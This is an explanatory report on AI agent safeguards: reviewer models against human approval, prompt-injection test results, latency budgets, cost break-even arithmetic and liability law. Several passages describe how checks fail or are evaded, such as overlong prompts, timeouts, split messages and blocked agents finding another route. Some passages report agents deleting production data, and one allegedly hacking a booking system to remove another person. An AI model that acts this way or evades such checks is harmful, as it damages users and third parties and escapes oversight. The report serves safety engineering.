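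The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Having a typical tester review commands after auto mode would therefore have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate.

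The testers had little reason to be careful, since the code wasn't theirs, and a developer guarding a company's database might check commands more closely. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The results Anthropic reports cover only dangerous commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the false positive rate matters too. Anthropic also sells auto mode, which did better in the study. Even so, the gap is too wide for any of these objections to explain easily. The study supports the claim that auto mode does better than people clicking through prompts as they ordinarily do. It didn't test people who set out to read every command, and Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

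Anthropic also studied real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from customers who share their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose the mode themselves. The engineers at Gusto and Nuro who return to manual approval do so for their most sensitive work, and if others do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious accidents even with equally good review.

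### The comparison between the two companies

Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare Claude Code and Codex. The testers wrote 72 scenarios containing planted instructions meant to make the agent leak data, commit fraud or help steal passwords. They withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times per model.

| Agent | Reviewer on | Checks off |
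|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Claude results provide almost no evidence of how well the reviewer works, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it is two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto-review cut successful attacks on Codex by about 70%, but an attacker who can try many times would still get through.

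Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model that it left out of the results. Both agents used a browser connection built for the test, without the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published the results. The comparison therefore describes how certain models and versions behaved in July 2026. The customer who paid for it had an interest in the outcome.

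### Who pays for the review

When auto mode launched, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned of a small effect on token use, cost and delay. Customers paid for the reviewer model's tokens. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging customers on its subscription plans for the reviewer and announced that their new sessions would start in auto mode from the following week. Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through the API or a cloud platform still paid for the reviewer, and auto mode stayed optional for them. Anthropic planned to change both within a month.

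Anthropic made both changes in September, according to its Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026). On 19 September, it moved these customers to a reviewer that runs on the server at no extra charge. On 28 September, it made auto mode the default for interactive sessions on every plan and cloud platform, unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode.

Claude Code used to send separate requests to the reviewer, and these showed up as usage. The server now checks actions as part of the agent's own model request, so there is no second request to charge for. Enterprise and API customers can still be charged if the server can't review a session, perhaps because a relay between them and Anthropic drops the request for a check. Claude Code then shows a notice and goes back to sending separate, billed requests. Since 6 November, this fallback has been off by default for some customers,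 including those behind relays. Claude Code instead asks the user about unchecked actions or denies them.

Anthropic also widened the review soon after it stopped charging for it. From 23 September, read-only and sandboxed shell commands had to wait for the check too, when it ran on the server. Under the old billing, this would have raised customers' costs for mostly harmless actions. The timing fits the idea that cost had limited what the reviewer covered, though Anthropic gave no reason for the change and still pays for the computing.

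OpenAI's reviewer is free for developers who sign in to Codex with a ChatGPT account, and its checks don't count towards usage limits, according to OpenAI's *Codex rate card*. The exemption covers only ChatGPT sign-ins. According to OpenAI's *Codex Pricing*, developers who use an API key pay ordinary API rates for the tokens Codex uses, so they probably pay for reviews too.

Both companies replaced a safeguard that cost them almost nothing with one that uses their own computing, and they absorbed the expense for most customers. Cost alone doesn't explain this choice, since it would have favored keeping the old safeguard, but a reviewer also makes the product more valuable. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and longer sessions use more tokens, which API customers pay for. A separate charge would have given customers a reason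 to turn the reviewer off, and they might have done so readily, since 25% of sessions already started without permission checks.

The new default is also least likely to affect those sessions, because auto mode applies automatically only where nobody has chosen a starting mode. A user who has saved bypassing as their starting mode is asked at most once whether to switch, and anyone who declines continues without the reviewer.

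## Latency budgets: when a check may make the agent wait

A reviewer model saves users from approving each action, but the agent still has to wait for the model's decision. Developers of fast products therefore set a latency budget, the longest delay they will accept from a check. They may state it in milliseconds or as a share of the application's total time.

Chat users most notice the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. In a long agent task, the time to finish the work matters more. A latency budget also has to limit how often a check may be slow. The median doesn't show how long the slow checks take, so engineers usually set a limit on the 90th percentile, the time that only the slowest tenth of checks exceed.

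### How small delays add up

Requests in TraceLab took an average of 4.3 minutes and 8.8 model calls. The median request took 38 seconds, while the slowest tenth took more than 6.4 minutes each. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex users waited about 3.1 seconds for the first token of each call.

If every call has to wait for a check, the added delay is the number of calls times the check's average duration. A 100-millisecond check adds 0.9 seconds (0.3%) to the average request, while a three-second reasoning check adds 26 seconds (10%). The median request makes only about two calls and takes 38 seconds, so the slower check would add roughly six seconds to it.

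The average delay per tool call is the right figure for estimating the total delay in a request, and it can be far above the median. In Codex logs, the median overhead per call, excluding the tool's own running time but including steps such as asking for permission or starting a shell, was 0.13 seconds. The average was 1.11 seconds because one call in a hundred lost ten seconds or more. An average request makes 10.8 tool calls, so its overhead comes to about 12 seconds, compared with the 1.4 seconds the median would give. Zhu and colleagues suspect that human or automatic approval causes many of the slow cases, and they call for faster automatic approval.

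A long chain of checks is also likely to include a slow one. If each check has a 10% chance of exceeding its limit, and the checks are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one of nine will exceed it. A request of average length will therefore probably include a slow check, even if the check meets its budget at the 90th percentile. For the median request, with about two calls, the chance is only 19%.

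Faster models make the same check more noticeable. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that earlier OpenAI models generated about 65 tokens per second, while GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark generates about 1,000. The typical step's 214 output tokens take 3.3 seconds at the old speed and 0.2 at the new one. A 100-millisecond check therefore equals 3% of the generation time at the old speed and almost half at the new one.

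OpenAI responded by speeding up its safety classifiers and making other changes, which together cut the time to first token by almost 45%. It later changed some classifiers to read only the new input at each call instead of the whole history. This saves time, but unless such a classifier keeps some record of earlier messages, it could miss a harmful request that an attacker has split across several messages.

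### Four places for a check

Developers can also reduce the delay by moving a check, but its position determines which harms it can prevent.

| Placement | Delay | What it can still prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model call | the whole check | the model acting on a harmful request | harm that the input doesn't reveal |
| Alongside the model call | only the part that outlasts the model's own delay | the release of an answer the program is holding back | actions the agent takes before the check finishes |
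| On the output as it streams | little, unless the program holds the output | the rest of an answer, or a command that hasn't run yet | the effect of text the user has already read |
| After the action | none before the action, perhaps some before the next step | further steps, or the model reading a harmful result | the action itself |

A check that runs alongside the model call uses time the user would spend waiting anyway. If the check takes *c* seconds and the first token takes *t*, the user waits an extra *c* − *t* seconds, or no extra time if *c* is smaller. With Codex's 3.1 seconds to first token, a three-second check would usually add almost nothing. With short contexts, the first token arrives after about 1.5 seconds, so the same check would add about 1.5 seconds.

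Whether OpenAI's classifiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons delay a response depends on the model, according to ByteByteGo's *How ChatGPT Optimizes its Agent Loop*, an article based on conversations with OpenAI engineers. For some models, the server sends text to the user immediately and cuts it off if a check fails. For more sensitive models, it holds the text until the checks pass.

Cutting off an answer works well enough when the first few sentences do little damage, but a program can't withdraw a bank transfer. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the Agents SDK, a check on the user's input runs in parallel with the agent by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time the input fails the check. Developers can change one setting to make the agent wait, which OpenAI recommends to those who "prefer safety and cost over latency".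 As with Linux's processor protections, many people will probably keep the default, which here favours speed.

Developers can compromise by starting the check and the model together but holding the first tool call until the check has passed. In TraceLab, the model took a median of 4.9 seconds per step, so a check of less than a second would usually finish before the agent had a command ready. The developer still pays for the model's work on requests that fail the check. If one request in a thousand fails, the wasted work costs an average of 14 units per request, or 0.1% of the price of a typical step.

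A check on the user's request can't evaluate an action that the model hasn't proposed yet. The toolkit runs input checks only on the first agent in a chain and output checks only on the final answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* therefore advises developers to put a check next to any tool that changes something. This check needs the finished tool call, so it can't run alongside the model, and the agent has to wait until it finishes. It also covers only tools that the developer has defined as functions, so the toolkit's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files and operating a computer bypass it. Applications built with the toolkit don't get Codex's Auto-review automatically either. The developer has to protect these built-in tools in some other way, such as with a sandbox or an approval step.

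A check after a tool call can replace the result with a rejection message before the model reads it. This is enough for a tool that only reads a web page, but too late for one that sends an email.

Developers who need several checks can run them at the same time, so the agent waits only as long as the slowest one takes. Three checks of 100, 200 and 400 milliseconds would then take 400 milliseconds instead of 700. NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel* warns that this can produce errors if a check changes the input, for instance by removing a name, because the result depends on which check finishes first.

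A budget also needs a rule for checks that run out of time. For security work, OpenAI recommends blocking the action if the review times out. If the program let the action through instead, an attacker could get past the check by slowing it down.

### A blocking check in under 100 milliseconds

Uber's guard for its customer-facing agents makes users wait while it checks their message and again while it checks the agent's final reply. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) set the guard's latency budget as a fixed share of the application's response time, which came to less than 100 milliseconds per check at the 90th percentile.

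The guard compares each message with a list of things the agent is supposed to do, and answers with a single token to allow or block it. The list and the instructions make up about 93% of the input and stay the same between checks, so the server can read them from its cache. The model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. In load tests on one chip, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds and the 90th percentile was 57 to 61 milliseconds. Once the load reached 30 checks per second, the slowest 1% of checks took more than 100 milliseconds. These times exclude network delays and the rest of the application. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't meet the budget reliably because each request had to travel to an outside server.

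The latency budget affected how many attacks the guard caught. In an early comparison, the model Uber chose had a median time of 95 milliseconds and approved 15% of attacks, while a slower model had a median of 150 milliseconds and approved 7%. Pal and colleagues ruled out the slower model because it exceeded the target, though it also blocked slightly more legitimate messages. Uber's later serving system is much faster, so the slower model might now fit the budget.

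The guard also rejects any prompt longer than 4,096 tokens, which affects 2.1% of production traffic. If the agent refuses those messages, it turns away more traffic than the guard's reported false positive rate of under 1% suggests. If it answers them unchecked, an attacker can bypass the guard by writing a long message.

Uber's design suits short customer requests better than coding sessions. The typical coding step's cached history is 29 times as long as the guard's input limit, so a similar guard for a coding agent could read only an excerpt, such as the user's request and the proposed command. Uber's guard checks the user's message and the agent's reply, but not the actions the agent takes in between. Its delay therefore doesn't grow with the number of steps, but the agent could complete a harmful action before the guard checks the reply.

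### Reasoning without writing it down

A guard that reasons before it decides is often more accurate than one that answers immediately, but it has to write out its reasoning one token at a time. Two research projects from 2026 trained guards to reason internally instead.

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) describes a guard called CoLaGuard, which began as a model that wrote out its reasoning. During training, the researchers removed the written steps one by one and had the model feed its internal state back in as the next input instead. CoLaGuard now takes six internal steps and then writes only its verdict.

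*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, which appends 32 trained placeholder tokens to the prompt. Eight represent the case that the prompt is harmless, eight the case that it is harmful, and 16 the comparison between the two. The model processes all 32 in one pass, as it does the rest of the input during prefill, so LR-Guard doesn't need to take its steps in sequence.

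The table compares both guards with the models they imitate, which write out their reasoning, and with Llama Guard 3, which doesn't reason. All have 8 billion parameters. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Guard | Reasoning | Time per check | Added over 8.8 calls | F1 on WildGuard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
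| Llama Guard 3 | none | 0.11 s | 1.0 s | 68.5 or 76.8, depending on the paper |
| GuardReasoner | written | 4.41 s | 38.8 s | 89.2 |
| CoLaGuard | internal, six steps | 0.34 s | 3.0 s | 89.4 |
| ARBITER | written | 9.82 s | 86.4 s | 89.1 |
| LR-Guard | internal, one pass | 0.51 s | 4.4 s | 88.9 |

CoLaGuard is 12.9 times as fast as its model, and LR-Guard is 19.4 times as fast as its own, with almost no change in accuracy. LR-Guard's time includes listing the words that make a prompt unsafe, and the verdict alone takes 0.07 seconds. The two projects timed their guards under different conditions, so small differences between their timings mean little.

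Internal reasoning explains only part of CoLaGuard's lead over Llama Guard 3. Sai and colleagues report an average F1 of 83.8 for CoLaGuard and 75.6 for Llama Guard 3 across their ten tests. When they removed the six internal reasoning steps from the finished guard, it still scored 80.9. Most of the lead therefore seems to come from its training, which drew partly on the same collections as the tests.

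Internal reasoning is also harder for people to inspect. LR-Guard can write out an explanation on request, which brings the total time to 2.8 seconds. But it learned to reproduce the explanations of the model it imitates, so the text may not show how LR-Guard reached its verdict. Both projects tested their guards on chat text rather than on agents' actions, and a guard would take longer if it had to read a long history.

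Such guards can cost less to run if the server checks many prompts together, but then each user waits longer. Islam and colleagues report 61 milliseconds per prompt for batches of 50, so a whole batch takes about three seconds.

### Whether delay matters more than money

A reasoning check that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 200 at 65 tokens per second takes about three seconds. At Claude Opus 5.5 prices, it costs 0.8 cents. The delay matters more than the cost only when somebody is waiting for the agent.

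If a check added three seconds of silence before every reply, it would spoil a conversation with a voice assistant, even if it cost very little. Only 5 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed needed responses in real time. Two of those five ran voice agents, and delay was their main obstacle to deployment. A voice assistant has time for a check like Uber's, but it would have to save slower checks for rare actions such as payments, when it can tell the caller to wait.

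In an interactive coding session, the check would add 26 seconds and 7 cents to an average request. If a developer who costs $60 an hour did nothing but wait, those 26 seconds would be worth 44 cents, about six times the price of the check. If the developer worked on something else in the meantime, the delay would waste little time and the 7 cents would matter more. Checking fewer actions can reduce both the delay and the expense. In OpenAI's snapshot of Auto-review, only 7.2% of actions needed a review, and at that rate a three-second check would add about two seconds to an average request. Waiting for a user to answer an approval prompt can take far longer if the user has left the desk.

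In an overnight job of 1,000 steps, the check would add 50 minutes, which nobody would notice if the job still finished by morning. It would also add $8 to a bill of about $32, so money is the tighter limit. Fifteen of the 20 teams could let their agents work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. The sample may understate how often delay is a problem, because Pan and colleagues studied agents that companies had already deployed, which excludes ideas that were dropped for being too slow.

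Delay therefore matters more than money when a person is waiting, but most of the agents in that sample didn't keep anyone waiting. An overnight job can still lose hours if a check stops it at midnight with a question nobody will answer until morning. For such a job, a slow reviewer that blocks one action and lets the agent try another way is better than a fast one that halts the run.

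## How to put a price on a safeguard

To decide whether a safeguard is worth shipping, a developer can compare its cost per action with the harm it prevents per action. The developer can calculate the cost fairly precisely from price lists and usage logs. The harm prevented is much harder to estimate, so it helps to calculate how much harm the safeguard would have to prevent to justify its cost.

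### What one action costs

A safeguard's cost per action has four parts:

extra tokens + *b* × (cost of a cache break) + *t* × (value of a second) + *f* × *h*

Here *b* is the share of actions on which the safeguard breaks the cache, *t* is the average delay in seconds, *f* is the false positive rate, and *h* is the cost of one false alarm. Strictly, *f* applies only to harmless actions, but nearly all actions are harmless.

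At $5 per million input tokens, a typical step costs 7.0 cents and a full cache break adds 68 cents. A safeguard that breaks the cache on one action in a hundred therefore adds 0.68 cents per action on average, not counting the cost of the check itself.

The value of a second depends on whether anyone is waiting. If a developer who costs $60 an hour does nothing else while waiting, each second is worth 1.7 cents. For an overnight job, it is worth close to zero. Prices for faster service give another estimate. Anthropic sells a fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, which adds 3.2 cents to a typical step on Claude Opus 5.5. If we assume a normal speed of 50 tokens per second and the full speedup, the step's 214 output tokens take 1.7 seconds instead of 4.3. The customer pays about 1.3 cents per second saved, or $45 an hour. Customers who can wait get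 a 50% discount for batch processing. An audit that runs after an action could use that discount, but it couldn't stop the action.

The cost of a false alarm varies even more. In Claude Code's auto mode, it is usually the cost of one retry, about the same as a typical step. But if Claude Code runs without a user interface and its reviewer keeps blocking actions, the process ends because there is no user to ask. Zhu and colleagues put the average cost at $1.01 per request and $9.70 per session, although the median session cost only 61 cents. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, false alarms add 0.03 cents per action if each costs a retry, 0.4 cents if each wastes an average request, and 3.9 cents if each wastes an average session.

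### The break-even rule

A safeguard pays for itself when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *f* × *h*

where *p* is the chance that an action causes harm, *r* the share of harm the safeguard prevents, *L* the loss when harm occurs, and *c* the running cost, including cache breaks and delay. Dividing both sides by *r* leaves *p* × *L*, the expected loss per action, on the left. The right side is then a threshold that a developer can calculate without knowing how often agents cause harm.

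The catch rate from a test is only a rough guide to *r*, the share of the loss that the safeguard prevents. Trębacz and colleagues found that most of the planted attacks that OpenAI's reviewer missed were minor, so the share of the potential loss it prevented may be higher than its catch rate. But the share could also be lower, because the reviewer never checks what an agent does inside its sandbox, and a blocked agent may reach the same harmful result by another route.

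### A reviewer model on the typical step

Suppose a two-stage reviewer like the one in auto mode checks every action. The example rests on these inputs:

- The reviewer reads a cached transcript of 20,000 tokens and 200 new ones. Both are assumptions, though auto mode's reviewer does get a much shorter transcript than the agent's.
- Its tokens cost 0.6 times as much as the agent's, the ratio between Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 per million and the older Opus models at $5.
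- The first stage writes one token and passes 8.5% of actions to the second, as in Anthropic's test. The second stage writes 500 tokens of reasoning, which is an assumption.

With cached reads at 0.1 times the fresh input price, the cost in units is:

- first stage: (20,000 × 0.1 + 200 × 1.25 + 1 × 5) × 0.6 = 1,353
- second stage, when needed: (20,200 × 0.1 + 500 × 5) × 0.6 = 2,712
- average: 1,353 + 0.085 × 2,712 = 1,584

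That is 11% of the typical step. Without caching, the first stage alone would cost 12,123 units, or 86% of the step.

If the reviewer checked only 7.2% of actions, the share in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the same arithmetic gives 114 units, or 0.8%. This is slightly optimistic because, with one review every 14 actions, about 2,800 new tokens accumulate between reviews instead of 200, which raises the overhead to 1.8%. The cache may also expire between reviews, since it lasts five minutes and 14 steps take almost seven at TraceLab's average pace. If the reviewer had to process its whole transcript again each time, the overhead would be about 8%. Paying for one-hour cache storage would keep it near 2.4%.

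At $5 per million tokens, a reviewer that checks every action costs 0.79 cents per action. False alarms add 0.03 cents if each costs one repeated step, bringing the total to 0.82 cents. With 83% of dangerous actions caught, the reviewer saves money once the expected loss without it exceeds 0.82 / 0.83 = 0.99 cents per action. A $1,000 loss once in 100,000 actions averages 1 cent per action, just above that threshold.

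At that accident rate, TraceLab's developers would have had about four such losses in their 432,510 tool calls. Reviewing every call would have cost about $3,550, including the cost of false alarms, and prevented about $3,590 of damage. Their total bill was about $40,400.

Nobody has published a reliable accident rate for coding agents, and an average can hide rare disasters. A $100 million loss once in ten billion actions averages one cent per action. At the rate Liu and colleagues recorded, GitHub Copilot users would make ten billion model calls in about 13 weeks. The uncertainty about the reviewer's accuracy matters little by comparison, since any true catch rate between 70% and 91% would put the threshold between 0.9 and 1.2 cents.

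### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one part of the example at a time. The last two rows use current prices for both the agent and the reviewer.

| Change | Running cost per action | Expected loss per action at which review pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 cents | 0.99 cents |
| Reviewer costs as much per token as the agent | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Reviewer catches only half of dangerous actions | 0.79 | 1.6 |
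| Each false alarm also takes a minute of a $60-an-hour developer's time | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| That developer waits for every review | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Transcript is 100,000 tokens long | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Reviewer has no cache | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Opus 5.5 agent with Sonnet 5.5 as reviewer | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Opus 5.5 agent with Haiku 5.5 as reviewer, equally accurate | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The waiting row is based on assumed times of half a second for the first stage and 7.7 seconds for the second, with an average of about 1.2 seconds per action. Even that wait costs more than twice as much as the reviewer's tokens.

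Haiku costs 0.28 cents less per action than Sonnet, but it is unlikely to be as accurate. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better both at detecting risk and at judging what the user intended. If the expected loss is one cent per action, Haiku is the better choice as long as the share of dangerous actions it catches is no more than 28 percentage points below Sonnet's. If the expected loss is ten cents, the gap can be no more than about 3 points.

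Developers can use the same method to decide whether to keep the second stage. The first stage alone catches about 10 percentage points more of the dangerous actions than both stages together, but the steps repeated because of its false alarms cost 0.6 cents per action. At the older prices, the second stage is worth having until the expected loss reaches 4.4 cents per action, and above that the first stage alone is better. If every false alarm also takes a minute of the developer's time, that threshold rises to about 80 cents. A developer could therefore use the first stage alone for an agent with access to a production database and both stages for ordinary work.

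These thresholds all compare the reviewer with no safeguard. If the reviewer instead replaces an approval prompt that takes a $60-an-hour developer five seconds to answer, it saves about 8 cents of working time and costs less than 1 cent. It then pays for itself at any level of risk, provided it catches at least as much as the developer would.

### Spending a hundred times as much on a few actions

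A developer could also spend the most on safeguards for the most dangerous actions. Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that the usual objection to expensive safeguards, that a company using them will lose to cheaper rivals, assumes that they make every action more expensive. If a safeguard makes a share *q* of actions *k* times as expensive, the total bill rises by *q* × (*k* − 1). Making 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive therefore adds 9.9% to the bill.

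The extra money could pay for many checks while the agent works, or for a different model that its developer has vetted more thoroughly or made easier to inspect. Gooen expects a market for very reliable agents alongside ordinary ones, and suggests that regulators might require approved agents for some sensitive decisions in AI development. If the idea works, research on safeguards that make an agent ten or a hundred times as expensive to run would be more valuable than it looks.

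The arithmetic depends on finding the dangerous actions. The table assumes that 0.1% of actions are dangerous and that every action the sorting method selects gets the hundredfold treatment. It leaves out the cost of sorting.

| Sorting method | Actions treated | Added to the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.1% | 10% |
| Auto mode's reviewer, both stages | 0.48% | 48% |
| Every action that leaves Codex's sandbox | 7.2% | 713% |
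| Auto mode's reviewer, first stage only | 8.6% | 850% |

Even a false positive rate of 0.4% makes the plan almost five times as expensive, because false alarms then outnumber dangerous actions. Dangerous actions that the sorting misses also never reach the expensive treatment, and auto mode's reviewer would miss 17% of them if it did the sorting.

Gooen's more promising suggestion is to organise work so that nobody has to guess which actions need extra care. A company gives a few trusted employees direct access to its bank account and makes everyone else send them requests. Similarly, a developer could give the production database password only to an expensive, carefully checked agent, and have ordinary agents ask it to make changes. Permissions would then determine which actions go to the expensive agent, at almost no cost. But they must cover only a small share of actions. If the 7.2%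 of actions that leave Codex's sandbox all received special treatment, a budget of 10% extra would let each one cost only 2.4 times as much as a normal step.

Gooen also expects customers to sort some tasks themselves, since they would pay a hundred times as much only for their most important work. That should work when the customer's own database is at risk, but it protects outsiders much less. One commenter asked what the "top n%" of tasks measured, and noted that developers already run classifiers on every prompt. Gooen replied that those classifiers mainly refuse directly dangerous questions, whereas the post is about tasks where reliability matters most, such as work on a critical database.

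Gooen concedes that the plan fails if risk is spread widely across tasks. The break-even rule shows how concentrated the risk has to be. Suppose the expected loss averages one cent per action and all of it comes from 0.1% of actions, so each of those carries an expected loss of $10. A hundredfold treatment costs an extra $6.96 per action, and if it prevents 95% of the harm, it saves $9.50. The treatment would cost more than it saves if those actions accounted for less than about 73% of the expected loss.

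Some harms are hard to concentrate in this way. An agent could leak a customer list a few names at a time, or introduce a security flaw through several edits that each look reasonable. A developer can look for such patterns by reviewing whole sessions. If a reviewer priced at 0.6 times the agent's rate read the typical step's full context once per session and wrote 500 tokens, the review would cost 73,425 units, about 6% of the price of a session of 84 typical steps. Batch processing would halve that cost, but any harm would already have happened by then.

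### Whether falling prices help

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Its earlier analysis found much more variation, with prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. It found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

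If the agent and the reviewer both become 13 times cheaper, the reviewer still adds 11% to the bill. A rival without one can still charge about a tenth less, so cheaper tokens alone don't remove the competitive pressure. But the cost of checking an action falls from 0.79 cents to 0.06, and the reviewer pays for itself once an action's expected loss reaches 0.08 cents, down from 0.99. Falling prices therefore make many more actions worth checking.

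The threshold falls much less when somebody is waiting, from 3.3 to only 2.4 cents, because the 1.2 seconds that a developer loses on each review still cost 1.9 cents. Once tokens are this cheap, a developer gains more by making the reviewer faster than by making it even cheaper.

The percentage would fall if the reviewer became cheaper and the agent did not, which could happen because developers tend to switch to the newest models. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of a fixed ability falls. If the agent's cost stayed the same and a reviewer of fixed ability became 13 times cheaper in a year, the percentage for the typical step would drop from 11% to about 0.9%. But a fixed reviewer may be unable to evaluate the actions of a much more capable agent. If the developer upgrades both together, the percentage hardly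 changes. More capable agents also get access to more valuable systems, so the losses they can cause may grow while the price of checking them falls.

### When someone else bears the loss

The break-even rule so far counts every loss, whoever suffers it. If the developer bears only a share *s* of the loss but the whole cost of the safeguard, it gains from shipping the safeguard only when

*s* × *p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + *f* × *h*

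If the developer's share is one tenth, the threshold in the reviewer example rises from 0.99 to 9.9 cents. Between those two figures, the reviewer would prevent more harm than it costs, but the developer would lose money on it.

The threshold also depends on the developer's share of the cost. If the developer bore a tenth of both the loss and the cost, the threshold would again be 0.99 cents. Customers who pay for a reviewer can apply the rule to their own losses. If the developer pays, as Anthropic now does for most auto mode customers, the reviewer is worth its cost to the developer only if the developer bears a large share of the loss or the reviewer brings in revenue.

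Contracts leave most losses with customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for deciding where a person should review the model's output. They also generally limit Anthropic's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and exclude lost data and profits. A company that spends $500 a month could therefore recover at most $6,000, or 6% of a $100,000 loss. At that share, the reviewer would save Anthropic more than it costs only above about 16 cents in losses per action. If the loss were all deleted data, the company might recover nothing. For consumers, the limit is the greater of six months of payments or $100, according to an excerpt recorded by ConductAtlas.

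An agent can also harm people who have no contract with its developer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The user who gained the place had little reason to pay for a stricter safeguard. Whether the person who was removed can recover the loss depends on the law.

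The EU's new product liability directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and its recitals, as reproduced by Lexaris, name AI providers as manufacturers and include software delivered through the cloud. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), people can claim compensation for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damaged property, and for lost data not used professionally. They must show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in very difficult cases they can accept that a defect was only likely.

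ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that, under the directive, a company selling an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer and can't use a contract to avoid a victim's claim. But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their bank login would bear any resulting losses themselves. The directive therefore raises the developer's share of the loss when an agent deletes someone's family photos, but not when it deletes a company's production database.

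The EU planned a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who supports a renewed European approach, discuss the gaps this left. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to revive such rules.

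The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new US safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that existing law may not make them liable. The main hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own, and it is unclear whether the model's developer or the business using it is to blame. Since January 2026, defendants in California can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). They can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was partly at fault, such as a user who had allowed every "python" command in advance.

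How much of the damage a developer pays for depends on whether courts apply negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm times the loss, a test much like the break-even rule. If courts applied this test perfectly, a developer would ship the reviewer whenever it was worth its cost, because leaving it out would make the developer liable for the damage. The developer would then owe nothing for the 17% of dangerous actions the reviewer missed. Under strict liability it would pay for those too, so it would have a reason to improve the reviewer further.

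Victims may be unable to prove negligence. If they recover their full loss but win only one case in five, the developer's share is 20% and the reviewer's threshold rises to about 5 cents. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety rules, argues that victims can't get the evidence they need from developers' labs and that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller companies. Its model bill would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm caused by the most powerful systems. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security.

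Several proposals in Congress would raise the developer's share by different amounts. A bill by Senators Hawley and Murphy would raise it only for harm from hacking, by making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. A draft by Representative Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties sue, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.

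A legal duty backed by a fine can make a safeguard worth its cost even if the developer bears none of the loss the safeguard prevents. But a fixed fine has little effect on a developer with enough traffic. At GitHub Copilot's recorded rate, an agent's users would make about 40 billion model calls a year. Reviewing every call would cost about $320 million at the older prices, and reviewing 7.2% of them would cost about $50 million. An annual fine of $1 million for having no reviewer would come to 0.0025 cents per call. Only a much larger fine, a fine that grows with the number of violations, or a ban on selling the agent without the reviewer would give the developer a financial reason to add it. Liability for damage works better here because the amount a developer owes grows with the harm its agents cause.
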